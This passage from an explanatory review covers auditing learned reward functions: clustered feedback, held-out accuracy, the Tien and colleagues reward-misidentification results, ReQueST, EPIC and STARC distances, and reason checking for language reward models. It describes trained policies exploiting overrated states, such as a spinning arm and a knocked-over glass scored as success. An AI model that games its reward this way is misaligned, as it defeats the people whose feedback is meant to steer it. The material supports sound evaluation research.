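3. It divides the questions among the clusters by weight but asks about at least one random state in each.
4. It chooses a form of feedback, taking into account how much effort it costs and how likely the person is to give it.
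5. A classifier learns from the answers and predicts the severity of side effects for every action, including those in states that nobody has judged.

With 20 questions and weights of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, the three clusters get 14, 5 and 1 questions. Without the one-question minimum, the last cluster would get none, and the program could never detect that it had underestimated the danger there.

The form of feedback can vary from round to round. The person may approve or reject an action, demonstrate a safe one, correct the robot as it moves, or choose the safer of two actions. Some forms also include how severe the harm is, and in one test the program used records of where people looked.

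A wrong answer now directly mislabels only one state instead of hundreds. But a dangerous outlier that the person is never asked about may still go undetected, because the robot starts by assuming that every action is safe, and the classifier may extend a "safe" answer from a normal state to a similar-looking dangerous one. Some forms of feedback also create wrong labels even without clusters. For example, if both actions in a comparison are safe, the person picks one at random, and the program records the other as unacceptable.

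### Results in four simulated domains

Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in four domains:

- In the navigation task, driving over grass is a mild side effect and driving over grass with puddles is a severe one.
- In the vase task, breaking a vase is mild on carpet and severe on a hard floor.
- In the push task, the robot must not push an unwrapped box through a hazard zone.
- In the Atari game *Freeway*, a chicken has to cross a road without being hit by cars.

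The method's average penalty was similar to or lower than that of every alternative with incomplete knowledge. One of these alternatives used the same feedback but chose states at random, so using clusters did no harm and sometimes helped.

Avoiding side effects can make the task take longer. The table gives the average score for finishing the task, which is mostly the number of moves, so lower is better.

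| Domain | Ignores side effects | Adaptive querying | Knows all side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 36.1 | 49.2 | 51.4 |
| Vase | 36.0 | 63.0 | 54.5 |
| Push | 39.8 | 46.2 | 44.6 |
| Freeway | 61,661 | 1,727 | 3,760 |

Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that the method doesn't substantially affect task performance. That is hard to accept for the vase task, where the cost rose by 75%, although it rose by 51% even for a robot with full knowledge. The navigation figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 13.7. In *Freeway*, a collision sends the chicken back, so avoiding side effects also speeds up the task.

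Using more clusters generally lowered the penalty. Anand and Saisubramanian compared two clusters with three in the first three domains, and three with five in *Freeway*. They attribute the improvement to the greater variety of states in the questions.

But the clusters were unusually easy to get right. The navigation task's only features were the type of surface and whether there was a puddle. These gave three possible combinations (bare concrete, dry grass and grass with puddles), so three clusters could separate them with no outliers. The vase task also had three combinations. The experiments therefore don't show how well the method works when a dangerous state is hidden in a cluster. A program simulated the feedback or took it from existing recordings, and the method assumes that people answer immediately and accurately.

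### Time saved and errors left in

Checking 20 members of each of five clusters takes 100 judgements, or five minutes per round at 3 seconds each. On Reacher, cluster ranking saved Zhang and colleagues 2,015 seconds over single comparisons, so seven rounds of checks would use up the time saved. On Cheetah, it saved 10,689 seconds, enough for 35 rounds. The checks are therefore practical for tasks that need many single comparisons, but not worth the time for tasks as simple as Reacher.

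The remaining errors may be tolerable if only the average matters. Urner shows that, with enough data, a learner that minimises its training errors loses at most four percentage points of accuracy for every 1% of labels that are wrong, whichever labels those are. If 5% are wrong, it loses at most 20 points. This bound assumes that new states come from the same source as the training data, which stops being true once a policy starts seeking out overrated states, as the arm did with the spilt glass.

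For a rare but serious error, a targeted search is a better use of time than a larger random sample. If each state's description includes the tilt of the glass, a program can sort all 500 members of a cluster by tilt and show the person the ten most extreme. This takes 30 seconds and should reveal a lone spill, provided somebody knew beforehand to check the glass.

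## Checking the learned reward against judgements of single states

Checking a small sample of a cluster's labels before training can miss rare mistakes, and a reward model can learn the wrong thing even from correct labels, so researchers also need to check the finished model. They usually hold back some of the comparisons during training and count how many the model predicts correctly, but this is a weak test when the labels apply to groups.

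### What held-out comparisons miss

Suppose a program sets aside a fifth of the 30,000 derived pairs from the glass example for testing. About 40 of the spill's 200 wrong pairs end up in the test set, and the test counts a reward model that has learned to treat the spill as a success as correct on all of them.

The test is also too easy because the program divided pairs, rather than states, between the training and test sets, so the model has already trained on about 160 other pairs containing each state in the test. Holding out whole states would fix that, but those states would still have their cluster's label, including any errors.

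The held-out pairs also can't test the order within a cluster. A reward model could rank the states in C backwards, putting the state with the fingertip furthest from the target first, and still match all 30,000 derived pairs as long as it ranked every state in C above every state in B.

### High accuracy and a useless policy

Held-out accuracy can mislead even without group labels. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on comparisons of whole attempts at three simulated tasks. These were Reacher, Feeding (a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth) and Itch Scratching (a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm).

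A program compared the attempts using the true reward. Tien and colleagues trained the reward model on 52,326 comparisons and tested it on 1,770 comparisons of 60 new attempts. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
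| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The fault lay in the learned reward rather than in the policy training. On Reacher, the learned reward gave the bad policy 45.0 points and the good one 3.4, so the bad policy was doing what the reward model scored highly. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, meaning that the learned reward has low error on test comparisons but leads to poor behaviour once a policy maximises it.

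The Reacher policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. Speed and reward had a slightly positive correlation in the training attempts, so the learned reward rose slightly with speed. If it rises by 0.1 per unit of speed, this adds at most 0.2 points at speeds of up to 2, which hardly affects any comparison, but it adds 5 points at a speed of 50, which can outweigh everything else.

Feeding failed for a similar reason. In nearly all the training attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward a smaller signed gap between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. The gap is negative when the spoon is behind the patient's head, so the model scored that position higher than a spoon in the mouth.

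Accuracy was unreliable even for choosing between reward models. When Tien and colleagues simulated imperfect human answers, some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% that had learned from less data. In another test, they hid the food particles from the reward model in the Feeding task. Success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilt the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so this information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

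These results seem to conflict with those of Christiano and colleagues, who nearly matched the true reward on Reacher with 700 comparisons. The most important difference between the experiments is probably that Christiano and colleagues kept asking for comparisons of the current policy's behaviour. A spinning arm would have appeared in the clips, and the person would have ranked it low. Tien and colleagues collected all their comparisons beforehand. Their 52,326 comparisons are also less varied than they might appear, since 324 attempts are enough to form that many pairs.

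A penalty for straying from the training states might seem a simple remedy. When Tien and colleagues tried one, performance got worse.

### An audit of the learned reward

A better test compares the learned reward with fresh human judgements of single states. It could go like this:

1. A program picks states from four sources: a random sample of each cluster, the edges of the clusters, the states with the highest predicted rewards, and the states that the trained policy visits.
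2. The program shuffles the states and shows them to a person one at a time, without the cluster, the group label or the predicted reward. The person calls each state bad, middling or good.
3. The program sorts the predicted rewards into the same three categories and counts the disagreements, separately for each source. It also reports how often the model and the person order two states the same way, separately for pairs within a cluster and pairs from different clusters.
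4. The team corrects the errors, retrains the reward model and the policy, and repeats the audit with new states.

In the glass example, the table of rewards gave −3.4 to the states in A, 0 to those in B and 3.4 to those in C. Cut-offs at −1.7 and 1.7 would separate bad, middling and good states. The spill has a predicted reward of 3.4, which falls in the good range, but the person calls it bad, so the audit records an error.

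The auditor should not see a state's group label, because someone who knows that the state came from the best cluster may look less carefully for faults. Ideally, the auditor is not the person who ranked the clusters, since that person may repeat the same misunderstanding.

Accuracy on pairs within clusters needs its own figure because pairs between clusters far outnumber them. If the person judges 15 states from each of 20 clusters, those 300 states form 44,850 pairs, of which only 2,100 are within a cluster. A model that ordered every pair within a cluster wrongly and every other pair correctly would still be right on 95% of all pairs.

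Three categories are too coarse to test most of the order within a cluster, because the person will often put two of its states in the same category. To check how the model ranks a fingertip at 1 millimetre against one at 5, the person has to compare the two directly. Seven such comparisons per cluster would add 140 judgements, or seven minutes at 3 seconds each.

### What 15 minutes of judging can prove

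Judging 15 random states from each of 20 equal clusters takes 300 judgements, or 15 minutes. Suppose the person and the reward model agree on all of them. By the sample-size formula used for checking clusters, the 95% upper bound on the overall error rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.010

For any single cluster, however, only 15 judgements count:

1 − 0.05^(1/15) = 0.181

The reward model could therefore be wrong about 18% of the states in one cluster even though its overall error rate is below 1%. If there are 20 clusters of 100 states each and all 18 errors are in one cluster, the overall error rate is 18 in 2,000, or 0.9%.

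The bound is even weaker for all 20 clusters together, because the person can be 95% confident only that no cluster has an error rate above 33%. Lowering the bound to 5% for each cluster considered separately takes 59 judgements per cluster, or 59 minutes in total.

These bounds apply only to the random sample. The other three sources can't give an error rate for the whole collection, but they are much better at finding serious mistakes.

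States at the edge of a cluster are more likely to be misfits because they are less like its other members. The program should find the edges in the original embedding, not on a t-SNE map. States with the highest predicted rewards should also be checked, because training pushes the policy towards states that the reward model overrates.

The states that the trained policy visits may be the most useful ones to judge. A random sample of 15 states from C has a 15% chance of including the lone spill. But the policy that went through the glass spent 40 of its 50 steps with the glass on its side. If a person judges five random steps from its attempts, the chance that none shows a spill is 0.2^5, or 0.03%.

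Retraining makes the old audit out of date. Once the reward model has learned to penalise spills, further training will push the policy towards other states that the model overrates. States that the team has added to the training data are also no longer a fair test, so each audit needs new states.

### Asking about behaviour that has not happened

Outside a simulation, finding a trained policy's mistakes by watching it means letting it break real glasses. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method for finding such mistakes before the agent acts. A program first explores the environment, usually with random actions, and learns to predict what each action leads to. It then constructs imaginary sequences of behaviour, and a person labels each step good, neutral or unsafe.

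The program constructs four kinds of sequence:

- Sequences with the highest predicted reward reveal states that the reward model overrates.
- Sequences with the lowest predicted reward provide more examples of unsafe states, which are rare in ordinary data.
- Sequences on which several reward networks disagree show where a new label is likely to change the model.
- Sequences unlike anything the person has labelled widen the range of the data.

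To build a sequence, the program maximises

usefulness + λ × log(probability of the sequence)

where usefulness is one of the four aims and the probability comes from the learned model of the environment. A large λ keeps the sequences realistic, while a small one allows stranger and potentially more informative cases.

The reward model estimates the probability that a step is good, neutral or unsafe, then averages the rewards for those categories, weighted by their probabilities. In a navigation task, the rewards were 1, 0 and −10. A step with a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe therefore gets a reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1.

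In that task, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap in the upper right corner. During training it started in the lower left, so it rarely came near the trap. For the test, Reddy and colleagues started it in the upper right.

The early training data showed neutral states in the lower left and good ones further up and to the right, at the goal. The reward model extrapolated from this and predicted higher rewards even further in that direction. ReQueST's first high-reward sequences therefore ended in the upper right corner, well past the goal, and the simulated user labelled them neutral. The final reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents trained with two alternative methods, which collected labels only for real behaviour in the training environment, never reached the goal in the test and fell into the trap 75% of the time.

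Reddy and colleagues designed the task to produce this contrast, and they wrote the model of the agent's movement by hand instead of learning it. When the agent started in the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the alternatives and sometimes did worse. None of the experiments involved people, and each used three random seeds.

Real people would also have to understand the constructed behaviour. Reddy and colleagues kept the sequences realistic in a car racing game with images as input, because less constrained ones became incomprehensible. Leaving out the sequences with the lowest predicted reward did the most harm there, because the car seldom left the road in the others.

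ReQueST might expose the spilt-glass problem by constructing a state in which the arm is on target and the glass is on its side. But a model of the environment is unlikely to construct such a state if its training data included no falling glasses.

### When every network makes the same mistake

Both ReQueST and the interface of Kompatscher and colleagues use disagreement between networks to choose queries. With group labels, treating agreement between the networks as evidence that the reward is right can be a serious mistake.

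ReQueST measures how far each network's predicted probabilities are from the average of all four. Suppose there are only two categories, good and bad. If two networks give a state a 90% chance of being good and the other two give it 10%, the disagreement is 0.37. If all four give it 99%, the disagreement is zero, whether the state is a success or a spill.

All four networks learn from the same labels and differ only in their random starting values. If the spill is labelled good because its cluster is, all four can learn to rate it as good, and nothing then prompts the program to request a judgement of it.

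Training each network on a different random sample of the derived pairs would hardly help. If the program draws a sample as large as the original data, with repeats allowed, each network still gets about 126 of the spill's 200 pairs, all of them wrong. Leaving out whole cluster rankings could make the networks disagree about C, but that would make all 100 of its states look doubtful, not just the spill.

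Disagreement between the networks is still a good way to find gaps in the data. In the navigation task, the uncertain sequences clustered around the borders of the goal and the trap, where new labels could refine the model. Leaving these sequences out hurt performance. Finding errors that every network shares requires independent judgements. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that rewards for language models become more vulnerable to correlated errors as they depend less on independent evidence.

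### Measuring the distance to the true reward

In a simulation, a program can compare the learned reward with the true one directly, but subtracting one from the other would be misleading. Doubling every reward changes all the numbers but not which policy is best. Conversely, rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are almost equal but lead to opposite behaviour.

A subtler change with no effect on the best policy is potential shaping. It gives each state a potential Φ and adds

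γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward, where γ is the discount on later rewards. For example, an arm could get a bonus for moving towards the target and lose it again for moving away. Over a long attempt, these additions cancel out except for a term that depends on the starting state.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed a distance called EPIC that ignores all these changes. It first converts both rewards to a standard form, which removes any shaping. It then calculates their correlation ρ over a chosen sample of transitions (moves from one state to the next):

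EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The EPIC distance is 0 if the rewards are equivalent and 1 if they are exact opposites. EPIC is a pseudometric, which means it can give a distance of 0 between two functions that are not identical (*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, 2025).

The distance depends heavily on which states are sampled. In the glass example, suppose the true rewards match the learned ones except that the spill is worth −6.1 instead of 3.4. Rewards that depend only on the state reached need no correction for shaping, so the distance can be calculated directly from their correlation, ρ. Over the 300 labelled states, ρ is 0.98 and the distance is 0.10. Over the states visited by the policy that knocks the glass over, the distance is 1, because the spill has a higher learned reward than the approach but a lower true reward.

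Gleave and colleagues ran a real test much like this, in which an agent had to get round a wall to reach a goal. They built a reward called Mirage that equalled the true reward except near one distant spot, where it was higher than at the goal. The table shows results for Mirage and for a reward learned from comparisons. The three distances are calculated over states visited by a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. Higher returns are better, and a policy trained on the true reward got −5.2.

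| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looked closer to the true reward than the reward that worked did when the two were compared on states from the random or the expert policy. It looked worse only on states from the mixture policy, because that policy often got past the wall and then strayed from the route to the goal. Gleave and colleagues conclude that any test of this kind, including watching a trained policy, can predict behaviour only for the transitions it covers.

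Tien and colleagues found the same with EPIC. Rewards learned from noisy answers were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect answers on the training states, but further from it on the states that the policies visited.

EPIC also comes with a guarantee. If a policy is optimal for the learned reward, its loss in true return is at most

16 × K × (size of the true reward) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

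where K is the largest factor by which an optimal policy visits a transition more often than the sample does. If the policy stays with the spilt glass once it has knocked it over, K is at least 300, because the spill was one of 300 sampled states. The bound is then more than a hundred times the largest loss possible in the example, so it guarantees nothing useful.

Another weakness of EPIC is that it removes the shaping by querying the reward model on transitions that may be impossible, such as an arm jumping across the table. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) that a learned reward is often inaccurate on transitions so unlike its training data. They propose a distance that accounts for which transitions can happen.

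*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of reward distances with stronger guarantees. One version picks a reference policy and calculates, for each reward, how much better or worse each action is than what that policy achieves on average from the same state. It then rescales the results to a standard size and measures the distance between them.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case loss. If the distance is small, maximising the learned reward can't lower the true reward much, and if it is large, some way of increasing the learned reward lowers the true reward severely. EPIC provides neither bound under their definition of loss, which covers any pair of policies and not just optimal ones. The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, so they don't apply directly to a robot arm.

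Both EPIC and STARC need the true reward, which nobody has outside a simulation. Gleave and colleagues suggest learning a stand-in from a large set of human judgements. If the stand-in is within 0.10 of the true reward and a new reward is within 0.05 of the stand-in, the new reward is within 0.15 of the true reward. They also suggest comparing reward models that come from different methods or data, because a result that several models share is more likely to be right. This inference is reasonable when the models' errors are independent, but it fails if they all learned from the same group labels.

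Auditing single states in a simulation needs no human time, but none of the figures from Zhang and colleagues, Kompatscher and colleagues or Metz and colleagues gives the share of single states that a reward model gets wrong after training on group labels. Metz and colleagues' correlations come closest, but one bad state barely changes a correlation, as the figure of 0.98 for the spill shows.

### Comparing rankings when the true reward is unknown

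People can still rank behaviours, even if they can't write down the true reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such rankings to test a reward with their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A program ranks the same attempts by their total reward and counts the pairs on which it agrees with the person (P) and disagrees (Q). Without ties, the coefficient is

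(P − Q) / (P + Q)

so it runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. With ties, the denominator becomes √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)), where X counts the pairs tied only under the reward and Y those tied only in the person's ranking.

For example, a self-driving car might have four options. A safe trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash, worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. The reward ranks the gamble above staying parked, but a sensible person would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

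Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who had to choose the better of two reward functions for a small simulated world with food and water. The one they picked trained the better policy in 65% of cases without the coefficient and 93% with it. However, a program rather than a human expert produced the ranking, using the score that defined success in the task, and the study's time savings don't include the time a person would need to produce a ranking.

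Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. This time a human expert, one of the researchers, had judged 148 pairs of clips. Agents trained on the finished rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% of the time otherwise. With only five or six people per group, both averages are very uncertain (standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points).

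Like other averages, the coefficient is poor at revealing outliers. If an audit covered every pair of states from different clusters in the glass example, the learned reward would match the person's judgements on 29,800 pairs and differ on the spill's 200, giving a coefficient of 0.99. The 2025 study found that coefficients based on 12 attempts closely matched those based on 1,200. This shows that a small sample can measure overall agreement, but not that it can find a rare error.

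The coefficient also ranks whole attempts, so an underrated state can offset an overrated one in the same attempt and mask the error. The formula works equally well for single states, so an audit could calculate the coefficient for each cluster. The coefficient is undefined if the reward model gives every state in a cluster the same reward, but that would at least show that the model has learned no order within the cluster.

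The 2026 study also turned the coefficient into a way of training reward models. For each comparison, the loss is

1 − tanh(α × (return of the preferred attempt − return of the other))

where α is a constant. The function tanh stays between −1 and 1, so no comparison can add more than 2 to the loss, however wrong its label seems. Reward models trained this way matched or beat those trained with the usual cross-entropy loss on three standard tasks, including Reacher.

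Muslimani and colleagues prove that, as α grows, wrong answers stop affecting which reward is best. With two possible answers, the proof requires each pair's label to be wrong less than half the time. A group label breaks this condition for an outlier such as the spill, because all 200 of its comparisons are certain to be wrong.

### How researchers test language reward models in 2026

A similar problem arises with language models, where a reward model can choose the better of two responses for a reason that won't hold for the next pair. Some reward models now write out their reasons before giving a verdict, so both the reasons and the verdict can be checked.

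Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared experts' reasons for preferring one response to another with those of 19 language models released over the preceding year. They used GPT-5 to break the experts' explanations into separate points. Each model then judged the same pairs of responses and gave five reasons for each pair. Another language model matched these reasons with the experts' points, counting each reason for at most one point. A model's rationale consistency is the average share of the experts' points that it found.

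In one example, a user wanted adverts of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that the expert preferred. The expert made four points, including that the other response left out the game's name and broke the length limit. Of these, o3 found three and o3-mini found none. Instead, o3-mini praised the preferred response for its emoji and for claiming to be under 100 characters.

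Across the whole test, the two models chose the right response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models reached only about 0.4 on that measure. Wang and colleagues call a right verdict for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but a model that relies on emoji isn't necessarily deceptive, so the term is a poor fit.

They also trained reward models by giving credit only when the verdict was right and the reasons matched the experts'. Compared with training on verdicts alone, this raised rationale consistency from 25% to 37% and accuracy on two difficult tests by 3 and 7 points. So the reasons seem to carry useful information. However, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict, and this training gives no credit for a good reason that no expert mentioned.

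Yang and colleagues likewise recommend evaluating the quality of the feedback separately from the capability of the policy trained on it.

A reward model for a robot arm outputs only a number, with no explanation, but a person can test what affects that number by changing one thing at a time. For example, two states with the arm in the same position should get very different rewards if a glass is upright in one and on its side in the other. If the rewards are nearly equal, they barely depend on whether the glass is upright, no matter how many held-out comparisons the model predicts correctly.
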